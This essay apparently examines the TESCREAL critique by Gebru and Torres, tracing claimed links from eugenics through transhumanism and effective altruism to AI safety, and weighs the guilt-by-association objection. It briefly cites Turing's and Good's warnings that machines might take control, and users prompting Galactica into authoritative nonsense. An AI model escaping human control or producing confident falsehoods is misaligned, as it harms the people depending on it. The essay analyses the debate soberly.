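# Guilt by Association in the TESCREAL and Eugenics Critiques of AI Safety

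## What do Gebru and Torres say links AI safety to eugenics?

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Much of its funding has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. Since 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have argued that AI safety and EA belong to a family of ideologies descended from eugenics, the project of improving a population's hereditary traits, in its older forms by controlling who has children. They call the family TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven ideologies. They say these ideologies also explain much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of mental work.

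Defenders of AI safety reply that this is guilt by association, which means condemning a person or an idea only because of a link to something bad. The argument could also be accused of the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim true or false by its origin alone. ("Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes.) Whether either charge is fair depends on what Gebru and Torres claim, and they make several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

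### The critics and their acronym

Gebru studies algorithmic bias. She co-founded the group Black in AI and later founded the research institute DAIR. She says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Nation's *Émile Torres* (2026) describes Torres as a philosopher and intellectual historian who has written four books. Torres was a member of the movement, and *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) gives the years of active membership as 2009 to 2019.

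The acronym TESCREAL started as a way to shorten a draft. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, Truthdig's transcript of a joint event in 2023, Gebru and Torres recall getting stuck while writing a paper on the beliefs behind the AGI race, because introducing people required long lists of their affiliations. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to a leading cosmist, had ties to the Rationalists and the effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism.

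In January 2023, Torres argued in *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a new series for the website Truthdig, that longtermism draws part of its strength from scientific racism. Torres followed this with a Twitter thread on the TESCREAL acronym in March and a long explanatory essay in June. The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence", in April 2024.

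Torres's June essay, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, explains the seven ideologies in roughly the order in which they emerged. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper, adds names and dates:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to re-engineer the human species into something better, a "posthuman" with, for instance, an indefinite lifespan or far greater intelligence.
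- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, libertarian in outlook. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation of a "Singularity", a point at which technological change, probably through self-improving AI, outruns human comprehension.
- Cosmism, in the modern form that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave it in 2010, is the hope that humans will merge with machines, spread through space and eventually re-engineer the universe itself.
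- Rationalism, in this context, is the outlook of a community that grew up around the blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members try to improve their reasoning with probability theory and the study of bias.
- Effective altruism took organised form in Oxford in 2011, with global poverty as its first concern.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. It grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s.

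### From Galton to the AGI race

Gebru and Torres begin with what they call first-wave eugenics. Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, wanted to improve the "human stock" by breeding. His followers encouraged people with favoured traits to have more children and tried to stop people they judged unfit from having any. Over enough generations, this would change how common traits such as intelligence were. California ran a forced sterilisation programme based on these ideas from 1909 to 1979.

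Julian Huxley, a biologist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, connects eugenics to transhumanism. He wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself". Torres presents the move from eugenics to transhumanism as a growth in ambition, from breeding the best possible human to creating something beyond the human.

Second-wave eugenics, as the critics use the term, pursues enhancement through genetic engineering and other new technology, which could in theory alter people within one generation and without controlling who has children with whom. Torres traces it to the genetic engineering of the 1970s, while Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, dates it to the 1990s. Torres says modern transhumanism took shape around 1990 by combining Huxley's aim with the new methods. Torres classes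 it as "liberal eugenics" because it leaves enhancement to free choice, whereas the older programmes used the state. Torres doubts that it would stay liberal in practice.

Torres traces the remaining ideologies back to transhumanism. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are variations on it. Rationalism follows because building a techno-utopia would take many very clever people, who would need to learn to think well. In this account, effective altruism arose when Rationalists turned to ethics, and longtermism arose when effective altruists took cosmology into account.

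The longtermist step is based on a calculation. Bostrom estimates that the reachable universe could hold 10⁵⁸ people living in computer simulations. If every possible person counts equally, then raising the probability of that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ is worth 10¹⁸ lives in expectation. That is more than 700 million times the number of people living in multidimensional poverty today, which is about 1.3 billion. Torres objects that, once somebody accepts this calculation, almost any present suffering looks small compared with securing the future.

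Gebru and Torres present AGI as the quickest way to get there. They also connect the term itself to transhumanism, since Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, in 2007, with the stated aim of a "transhuman AGI". Gebru told the Truthdig audience that she had long sensed a eugenic undertone in the field and was surprised to find the link so direct. Funding is also part of their case. Globaia reports that the company DeepMind drew early funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom Gebru and Torres place in or near the bundle. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, raised US$704 million within a year, including US$500 million from the firms of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a celebrated effective altruist.

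Torres writes that longtermists pioneered the field of AI safety because they believed paradise depends on AGI, but a badly made AGI might kill everyone first.

Jaiswal quotes Gebru and Torres as granting that not everyone who works on AGI holds these beliefs, and Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits. Gebru and Torres's thesis is about the people who set the goals and provided the early money.

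### Why treat seven ideologies as one?

Torres gives four main reasons for grouping the TESCREAL ideologies together. First, each ideology grew out of earlier ones, and Torres compares the result to suburbs that have sprawled together until nobody can find the borders. Second, their memberships overlap, with the same few dozen names recurring. Third, they share a techno-utopian vision of radical abundance, immortality and a posthuman civilisation among the stars. Fourth, they have influence in AI, without which, Torres remarks, people might just chuckle and move on.

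In Jaiswal's summary, the joint paper treats common roots and overlapping communities as a single property and adds an eschatology (a doctrine of last things, here both a paradise and an apocalypse), discriminatory attitudes, and influence. Torres's four reasons could all be true of a community with no racists in it, although the June essay does mention eugenic tendencies as a further common trait. But the joint paper makes prejudice one of the properties that define the bundle, so anyone who accepts the grouping on the paper's terms has already accepted a good part of the accusation.

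The definition of who belongs to the TESCREAL bundle also varies. The June 2023 Truthdig essay first uses "TESCREAList" for someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later for anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, reproduces a post in which the word means someone who accepts "the Silicon Valley worldview". These definitions cover different people. It is fair to ask people to answer for a doctrine they endorse, but a link can be a shared office or a donor, so the looser definition is open to the complaint of guilt by association.

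### Doomers and accelerationists

In this debate, a "doomer" thinks AGI is likely to kill everybody, and an "accelerationist" wants companies to build it as fast as they can. Grouping them together looks perverse. Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, has endorsed military strikes on data centres to delay AGI, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation. Andreessen also had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, apparently with pride.

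Torres answers that Andreessen and Yudkowsky both want the posthuman future but disagree about how AI will affect the chances of reaching it. Andreessen thinks advanced AI will very probably help, while Yudkowsky thinks that an AGI built under anything like present conditions would destroy that future. Torres's best evidence is Yudkowsky's reply when someone asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. Yudkowsky wrote that enough must survive to rebuild, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page on the paper, quotes Torres making the same point about effective altruists and "effective accelerationists", whose visions of the future Torres calls "more or less identical".

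Gebru puts more weight on what people do. Musk invested in DeepMind, became alarmed when Google bought it, and helped to found OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then decided it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extinction risk, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. Musk signed the letter and then launched an AI company, xAI. Gebru told the audience that he launched it the next day, but Globaia puts the gap at three months. The longer gap does little to weaken the pattern, in which each alarm about AGI has ended with another company trying to build it.

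The grouping fits someone like Yudkowsky, who has described the transhumanist future he hopes for. It fits Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio less well, two pioneers of deep learning who now warn about extinction. Gebru said that neither had been in the bundle, and she linked their change of mind to people around them who were. She may be right about that influence, but a person can fear extinction simply because they want humans to go on living, without wanting a posthuman future.

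### Four claims, and one that needs no history

The critics make at least four separate claims, one of which is that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics. In their paper's abstract, Gebru and Torres say that the "normative framework" behind much of the pursuit of AGI comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.

The attitude claim is that racism, ableism, classism and similar prejudices persist in these communities today. The abstract introduces this claim with "as a result", suggesting that the lineage produced the prejudice. But the claim needs separate evidence, because a movement can lose its founders' prejudices or acquire new ones. Torres points to a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996 and to leading longtermists' approving citations of Charles Murray, who is notorious for his writing on race and IQ.

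According to the goal claim, creating superior posthumans or machine successors is itself a eugenic aim. Intellectual ancestry has little bearing on this claim, since the aim could be eugenic even if its supporters had never heard of Galton, and Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society cannot make it eugenic. Whether the claim is true depends on what "eugenics" means, and in particular on whether the word covers freely chosen enhancement as well as forced sterilisation.

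The testing claim concerns engineering. Gebru and Torres make it before they mention eugenics in their abstract, a copy of which is at the Center for Genetics and Society. To test a system, engineers need to know what it is for, under what conditions it will run and what would count as failure. A system for doing any task in any circumstances has no such specification, so no set of tests could show that it is safe.

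The companies and researchers building AGI disagree about what it is. OpenAI's charter describes systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Peter Voss, who claims a part in coining the term, describes a computer that matches the thinking of a well-educated person. Globaia gives the example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising papers and solving mathematics problems, among other tasks. Users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects such as eating crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

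None of these premises is about Huxley or anyone's views on race. If historians showed that transhumanism had no connection with eugenics, a system without a defined purpose would be just as hard to test. Nor would the history change if engineers found a good way to test such systems, perhaps by limiting what they can do in each setting. In the abstract, Gebru and Torres bring up eugenics to answer the separate question of why people treat AGI as an obvious goal if nobody can properly test it.

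Gebru and Torres close by asking their colleagues to build systems for specific jobs, each with safety procedures to match, instead of pursuing AGI. This advice follows from their claim about testing and does not depend on the history either. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) similarly lists disagreement over what AGI is and disputes about motives and values as separate controversies, and cites Gebru and Torres under the second.

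### The case in 2026

Torres now argues mainly from AI safety's goal. In *AI Safety, Explained*, from September 2026, Torres writes that the ultimate aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are broadly "pro-extinctionist". In Torres's account, a posthuman utopia requires very powerful technologies, which could destroy humanity before the utopia is reached. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed in 2000 that people stop developing them, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept a ban because it would also forfeit the utopia. So when Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, it covered any event that would prevent the utopia, including a permanent halt to developing these technologies. Alignment, the central problem of AI safety, means ensuring that a superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe. Torres concludes that, under these definitions, an "aligned"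 superintelligence is one that brings about the posthuman future, in which a new species replaces humanity.

This argument is stronger than the genealogical one, and it captures something true about how the field's founders thought. Its weak point is that it substitutes one definition into another. An AI that killed everyone would also prevent the utopia, so Bostrom's definition covers extinction as well as the failure to reach utopia. A researcher can work on alignment out of fear of death and have no interest in utopia. The conclusion therefore applies only to people who hold both concerns, and Torres partly concedes this with the phrase "as traditionally conceived".

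The campaign has also become more organised. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) reports talks with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute".

Other researchers have begun to use the lineage to explain what they observe in the field. In *Whose Safety*, Silva and Oduro (2026) ask why racial harm so rarely counts as a safety problem. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought presents one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as if he were the human being in general. They cite Gebru and Torres for the movement's eugenic roots and conclude that the neglect of anti-Blackness is not accidental.

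They then used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that safety research grew from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Direct harm to society comes up in 78% of the papers on ethics but in just 11% of those on safety. Among 254 race-focused papers from all fields, 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety.

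Some of this gap comes from the method. The classifier had to give each paper exactly one main category, and Silva and Oduro's definition of "AI ethics" includes discrimination while their definition of "AI safety" does not. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore tend to be classified as ethics, however its authors saw it. The method explains less of the 3 in 254 figure, which concerns the vocabulary the papers use. That figure is good evidence that the two fields have divided up the subject, with race going to AI ethics. It is much weaker evidence about where AI safety came from, since a field that grew out of nuclear engineering and cared only about very large disasters could produce the same numbers.

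## Does the historical record support the lineage?

For the TESCREAL ideologies to descend from eugenics, something has to pass from Julian Huxley to the Extropians, from the Extropians to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and from those two into effective altruism and AI safety. "Descend" could mean that one writer read another and adopted his ideas, or that the same people belonged to both groups. It could also mean only that two groups use the same word, which would be poor evidence of a lineage.

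### Huxley and the Extropians

Huxley was a committed eugenicist. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) traces his involvement to 1925, when he became a Fellow of the Eugenics Society. He sat on its council from 1931, was its vice-president from 1937 to 1944, and became president many years later. He sketched transhumanism as a new religion in February 1951 and published his essay on it in 1957. Dunér finds that he wanted to change people biologically as well as improve social conditions, though some transhumanists say he wanted only the latter. All his life he argued for discouraging people with "inferior" genes from having children. Huxley therefore supported both eugenics and transhumanism, and the remaining question is how much of this thinking reached the Extropians.

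The Extropians' reading list suggests that Julian Huxley had little direct influence on them. Max More, who co-founded the journal *Extropy* in 1988, printed a list of books that he thought embodied Extropian ideas. It included *Man into Superman* by Robert Ettinger, the physics teacher who launched cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them), and a book about reprogramming the brain by Timothy Leary, the advocate of psychedelic drugs. Huxley appears at second hand in two of the books. One, about extending life, mentions his "trans-humans" in passing, and the other, about natural resources, cites his work on evolution.

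The evidence for a link is stronger for the word "transhuman". In 1965 the science writer D. S. Halacy borrowed it from Huxley for a book on cyborgs. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who later renamed himself FM-2030, used Halacy's book around the time he began promoting the word. In 1989 he published *Are You a Transhuman?*, which More reviewed favourably in *Extropy*. The word could plausibly have passed from Huxley to More this way, but Esfandiary said he must have hit upon it while teaching.

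More says that Huxley's use of "transhumanism" came to light years after the modern movement had coined the term independently. That is a little hard to square with a 1991 glossary in his own journal, *Extropy*, which credits Huxley with "transhuman" and More with "transhumanism" only a year after More says he coined the latter. Huxley had in fact coined "transhumanism", not "transhuman". By 1993 the glossary no longer mentioned him. Still, someone can know that Huxley used a word without having read him, and Dunér accepts that More may have invented transhumanism anew. Extropians do not seem to have read Huxley widely later either. In *The first transhumanist*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Quinn (1998) asked whether anyone knew Huxley's writing. Quinn's follow-up the next day quotes a member who did, and who thought people had neglected Huxley's cultural thinking.

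Historians disagree about the lineage. Elise Bohan calls the supposed link between Huxley and the modern movement an error, though Dunér points out that Bohan relies on what More and his fellow transhumanist Natasha Vita-More have said. Alison Bashford sees a clear continuity and thinks the only real difference is the place of the individual. That is a substantial difference, since Huxley thought about the whole species and, in the 1930s, wanted a scientific elite to plan society, while the first issue of *Extropy* rejected central planning altogether. But Huxley was already dismissing the idea of "eugenic policemen" in 1926, and he moved towards individual choice as he got older.

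Dunér takes a middle position. She finds the similarities between Huxley and More uncanny at times (both described life as a struggle against entropy, for example), but she warns that similarity does not prove influence. She also thinks the wider cultural trends would probably have gone the same way without Huxley. She prefers to speak of a "eugenic impulse" rather than call transhumanists the heirs of eugenics. The phrase comes from the historian Nathaniel Comfort and means the wish to relieve suffering and to perfect people, which Dunér also finds in ordinary medicine. If this impulse is what transhumanists inherited, it does not distinguish the TESCREAL family very well, since it would also cover prenatal testing.

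The critics can also argue for the lineage without relying on Huxley. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, presents Ettinger as continuing a tradition that the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal started in the 1920s. In 1923 Haldane predicted that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and Dunér counts him among the scientists who kept arguing for eugenics after the Second World War. So one of the movement's leading figures names a eugenicist among its ancestors. This supports a connection between the two bodies of thought, but a great deal of twentieth-century biology has the same kind of ancestry.

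### From the mailing list to Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The next step is much easier to establish because many of the same people were involved. Bostrom posted to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, and in his history of transhumanism he calls it perhaps the most important thing the Extropy Institute did. He recalls the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg as being among its more thoughtful regulars. Yudkowsky joined the list as a teenager, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, which at first aimed to build a superhuman AI and later turned to the dangers of building one.

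In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. Sandberg and More contributed to its founding FAQ. Bostrom says the association was meant to cover the whole political spectrum and to be more academically respectable, without the "cultishness" that critics saw in earlier groups. The association was a reform of the Extropian movement by people who had taken part in it, so the movement directly influenced the association as well as sharing members with it.

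But the Extropians did not supply everything that the critics object to. R. U. Sirius edited a transhumanist magazine in the late 2000s. In Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, he tells Torres that he heard a lot about life extension then and very little about trillions of future people, and that most of the transhumanists he met thought of themselves as ordinary liberals. Torres agrees with both points, and says that transhumanists initially cared about their own chance of living forever, but that the emphasis shifted during the 2000s as they realised how large the future could be.

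That shift also has sources in academic philosophy. Bostrom's history gives a prominent place to *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher who was not an Extropian. The book discusses what people owe to future generations. Any account of longtermism's origins therefore has to include Parfit, and the argument that future people matter does not require any view about enhancing them.

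### The other roots of effective altruism

Effective altruism has an obvious source outside transhumanism. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that people in rich countries should give far more to relieve famine, because they could prevent terrible suffering at little cost to themselves. In 2007 two former hedge-fund employees, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to find the charities that help people most per dollar. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023) dates Giving What We Can to 2009 and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours to 2011.

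Even some hostile writers give this account. *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, presents effective altruism as an application of consequentialism, the theory that the right action is the one with the best results. It adds that from the outset the movement included animals, one of Singer's causes since the 1970s.

These dates are a problem for Torres's claim that effective altruism arose when Rationalists turned to ethics. GiveWell was founded two years before LessWrong, and Giving What We Can began in the same year as LessWrong. Yudkowsky had been blogging about rationality since 2006, so he may have influenced effective altruism's first organisations, but they do not appear to have grown out of his work.

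Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, gives a more radical account in her working paper *Effective Altruism* (2023), which calls the movement "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that its leaders and funders use charity to make transhumanism seem like a natural next step. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* quotes her as writing that the key architects "were all directly or peripherally involved in transhumanism", and that global poverty was merely a stepping stone. In her account, the public heard about giving to the poor, and committed members then learned that the core cause was existential risk.

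Part of the lineage is well supported. Ord and Bostrom published a paper defending cognitive enhancement in 2006, three years before Giving What We Can began. The Centre for Effective Altruism later shared an Oxford office with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Transhumanists were therefore connected to the poverty movement from its beginning, and the two groups were not clearly separate.

The claim that poverty was a front needs more evidence than this, though. "Peripherally involved" could describe many people in Oxford philosophy, and involvement in two causes does not show that one of them is fake. A movement might also sincerely believe in both causes and lead with the less strange one because it is better marketing. That would still be somewhat misleading, and newcomers might be right to resent it. But by its own count GiveWell directed more than $140 million to charities in 2018,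 which would be hard to explain if poverty were only a front.

The history seems better explained as a merger between people who wanted to give effectively and people who wanted to prevent existential risk, both of whom liked expected-value calculations. If so, the lineage claim is about right for the longtermist wing and mostly wrong for the charity evaluators.

### Who first worried about AI?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky are central to the history of AI safety as an organised field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its founding ideas to them. They say *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, turned these ideas into a technical agenda. They connect the paper's problem of "negative side effects" to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that does enormous damage because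 its only goal is to make paperclips. They also describe effective altruism as a heavy influence on the field.

Torres makes a similar case about the companies, telling Sirius that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis went to many transhumanist conferences and that his co-founder Shane Legg spoke at the Singularity Summits. These connections help explain who built the field and who was interested in AGI when few others were.

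The worry is older and came from elsewhere. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we want. This is very close to what researchers now call the alignment problem.

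In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described an "intelligence explosion". He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make. Bostrom quotes the passage up to that point, but Good's sentence adds the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

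None of these three got the idea from the Extropians, who did not exist yet. If anything, they influenced later transhumanists, who drew on both cybernetics and Good. Anyone who thinks about AI can arrive at the same premises, that machines might become more capable than we are and might not do what we want. Hinton and Bengio had spent decades building neural networks before they raised the alarm in 2023, so whatever influence the TESCREAL circle had on them, they also had plenty of direct evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

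The AI safety field has outgrown its founding circle of a few dozen transhumanists. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 20,690 authors, 9,634 had written only on safety. Roughly 87% of those safety authors had just one paper in the collection, so many may be students or people who worked in the field only briefly. The study sorted papers by keyword and did not measure what their authors believe, so someone who writes about "robustness" might be a longtermist or might never have heard of longtermism.

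### The evidence of racist attitudes

The critics' best-known evidence for the attitude claim is a message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, when he was a 23-year-old graduate student. Torres reproduces it in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*. Bostrom wrote that Black people are "more stupid than whites", and that he liked this sentence and thought it was true. He said he did not dislike Black people or want anyone to treat them badly, and then used a racial slur to show how he thought others would hear the sentence. He was arguing that people outside the list would react badly to such blunt speech.

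Bostrom published an apology in January 2023, after learning that somebody was going through the archives. He repudiated the message, called his use of the slur repulsive and mentioned donations to charities including the Black Health Alliance. But he also wrote that he would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether genes play any part in group differences. Torres takes this as a sign that he still believes what he wrote in 1996. That reading goes further than the apology, in which he declined to judge the question. Readers understandably found the apology inadequate, though, because he had asserted the claim confidently as a student and would not say it was false when apologising for it.

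Sandberg said Bostrom's message did not fit the man he had known for 25 years, and added that it had become more offensive as the culture changed. People who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as offensive then. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words. Oxford University investigated and, according to Bostrom, told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology was sincere.

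Torres puts more weight on what Bostrom wrote later. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, one of the founding documents of longtermism, lists "dysgenic" pressures as one such risk. Dysgenic is the opposite of eugenic, and earlier eugenicists used fears of dysgenic trends to justify sterilisation. Bostrom wrote that intellectual achievement seemed to go with lower fertility "in some places", and that if this continued long enough we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. Torres suspects a racial meaning, given which groups had lower birth rates at the time.

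The passage does not mention race, and Bostrom plays down the risk. He points out that IQ scores had been rising, and says that natural evolution is much too slow to matter before other developments make the issue irrelevant. So he was not raising an alarm about dysgenics. Still, he took the basic eugenic worry seriously enough to include it on a list of threats to humanity, which is odd. Torres has a stronger example in a later chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, which repeats the claim about IQ and fertility. One of the papers they cite for it compares the test scores and birth rates of white and nonwhite people.

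Torres has found other cases. In a leaked email, Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many Rationalists admire, wrote that "human biodiversity", the view that groups differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, was probably partly correct. Carla Zoe Cremer, a critic of effective altruism who knows the movement well, says that intelligence plays a dominant role in it and that surveys sometimes ask members for their IQ. The early eugenicists also cared a lot about IQ, though caring about it does not make someone a racist.

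In June 2024 the Guardian added Manifest, a forecasting conference, to the list. It took place at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue whose owners also run LessWrong. The guests included several people known for promoting eugenics or racial theories of intelligence, and the writer Richard Hanania, who had once written for white-supremacist websites under a false name and has since disowned those articles. One of the organisers, Austin Chen, defended the invitations on the Effective Altruism Forum, where some attendees said the guest list had made them uncomfortable. This suggests that parts of the Rationalist scene will tolerate views that most institutions would not. It is weaker evidence about AI safety researchers, most of whom were not there.

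Transhumanist documents, however, explicitly reject racism. Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" calls it unacceptable, and the FAQ he mostly wrote for the World Transhumanist Association rejects both the coercion of the old eugenics and its assumptions about race and class. Torres thinks the other evidence outweighs such statements. But Torres went looking for damning examples, and a search like that would find some in almost any community with decades of public archives, so we cannot tell from it how common these attitudes are.

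Surveys make it unlikely that the typical effective altruist or alignment researcher is on the far right. About 3,500 people answered the research group Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of effective altruists, and roughly three-quarters placed themselves on the left or centre-left. The consultancy AE Studio published a smaller survey in 2024, covering about 250 effective altruists and just over 100 alignment researchers, and found hardly any conservatives in either group.

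However, people chose whether to answer these surveys, and a question about politics doesn't measure views on race. Being on the left is also weak evidence that someone rejects eugenics, since left-leaning progressives were among its supporters in the early twentieth century, as Bostrom notes in his own history. A more useful survey would ask a representative sample about group differences and compare their answers with those of, say, other graduates in technical jobs. Without one, the fair conclusion is that some prominent people in these communities have expressed or tolerated such views, and that nobody knows how many of the rest share them.

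### How strong is each link?

| Link | What the evidence shows | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley to the Extropians | A word that probably travelled through other writers, and similar ambitions, but little direct influence | Partial |
| The Extropians to Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Shared membership and direct influence | Strong |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky to effective altruism | Shared people and ideas in the longtermist wing, with separate origins for the charity work | Partial |
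| These communities to AI safety | Founders, funding and early ideas for the organised field, though the worry about AI is older | Strong |

The evidence is strong for the links between people who knew each other or read each other's work. The connection to eugenics depends on earlier links, through Huxley or Haldane, and the evidence for those is mostly similar hopes and the borrowed word "transhumanism".

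## Why do defenders call this guilt by association, and how do the critics answer?

Defenders of AI safety say that Gebru and Torres's case comes down to a bad argument:

1. AI safety has links to eugenics.
2. Eugenics is bad.
3. So AI safety is bad.

The conclusion does not follow, because plenty of harmless things have links to bad ones. Anyone who wants to rescue the argument has to show why this particular link makes the thing bad. In *Looking into the shadow*, a paper on reproductive technologies, Cavaliere (2018) gives a better version: past eugenics was wrong because it had certain features, a present practice has the same features, and so the practice is wrong too. This version is valid, but the features alone are enough to show that the practice is wrong, so the comparison with past eugenics is unnecessary. For example, if forced sterilisation is wrong, we can condemn a clinic that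 does it without mentioning Galton.

Gebru and Torres can say they are pointing to shared features, but their opponents think they rely mostly on the links. The opponents have made this complaint in several ways, which challenge different parts of the case.

### The eugenicist ancestor

In *Against TESCREALISM*, a blogger who writes as an effective altruist argues against the idea that movements inherit guilt. As the blogger reads Torres, eugenics spread like an infection from an early user of the word "transhumanism" to every group that transhumanists later mixed with. The blogger objects that, by this logic, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too. The blogger also says that John Rawls, the liberal political philosopher, supported eugenics, and asks whether we should therefore discount all his ideas and everything that grew out of them.

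The critics can agree that we shouldn't. People don't inherit guilt, but movements can inherit attitudes and aims, and the critics claim that this one did. Torres also makes the stronger claim that transhumanism is itself a form of eugenics, not just descended from one. If Torres is right, the comparison with Rawls fails. A follower of Rawls can drop his views on eugenics and keep his theory of justice, but a transhumanist who gave up the aim of improving human nature would no longer be a transhumanist.

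So the ancestor example shows only that lineage doesn't justify blame. It doesn't show that the lineage is false, and it doesn't weaken the claims about attitudes and goals, provided the critics support them with evidence about people today.

### Inventing a group to condemn

The blogger parodies the TESCREAL bundle by imagining someone who wants to discredit democracy but has no argument against it. This person invents an ideology called "Demotism", meaning rule of the people, counts fascism, communism and democracy as its branches, and then points out how many people Demotism has killed. The blogger adds that some opponents of democracy really do argue this way. People use a similar method to smear moderate Muslims when they lump them together with ISIS. The method proves too much, since anybody can build a group like this around anything.

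In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, an essay cross-posted to LessWrong, Torres argues that the bundle isn't arbitrary because nobody can fully explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven ideologies, and because the acronym picks out people who believe we ought to create one or more posthuman species. Torres adds that other writers have noticed the same outlook and given it their own names. The astrophysicist Adam Becker, for example, wrote about an "ideology of technological salvation" before he came across Gebru and Torres's work.

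Becker's independent discovery is decent evidence that the outlook exists. But needing several ideologies to explain an event doesn't make them one ideology. A historian of the Second World War has to mention fascism, communism and democracy, so by that test Demotism, which groups all three, would easily count as a single ideology.

A shared belief in creating posthumans is a better basis for grouping people, because it is fair to criticise people for a belief they hold. Grouping them this way also makes the acronym less necessary. One LessWrong commenter suggested calling them "posthumanists" instead. Torres replied that academics already use that word for something quite different, but accepted that "TESCREAL" is a strange word that needs explaining.

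The label is also pejorative. Torres writes that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since Gebru and Torres introduced it for people they regard as racist, sexist and dangerous. Another commenter complained that Torres documents the shared vision of the future at length but gives no sources for these much graver accusations. Torres has given sources elsewhere, such as Bostrom's 1996 email. Still, the Demotism parody is most effective against these accusations, because an email from one transhumanist is very little evidence about the people who run a malaria charity, even if they share a label. The parody therefore weakens the attitude claim as a claim about the whole bundle, but it doesn't affect the goal claim as applied to people who do want to create posthumans.

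### Peter Thiel and the Red Cross

The blogger also objects to Torres's criticism of Luke Muehlhauser, who had worked for an organisation that Thiel funded. The blogger asks whether everyone at the Red Cross would be bad if Thiel gave it money.

The critics' best answer is that Thiel did more than donate. Torres writes that Thiel founded the Singularity Summit with Yudkowsky and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and that this conference helped DeepMind get its first money from him. Torres finds similar ties at Anthropic. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Anthropic's early backers included GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

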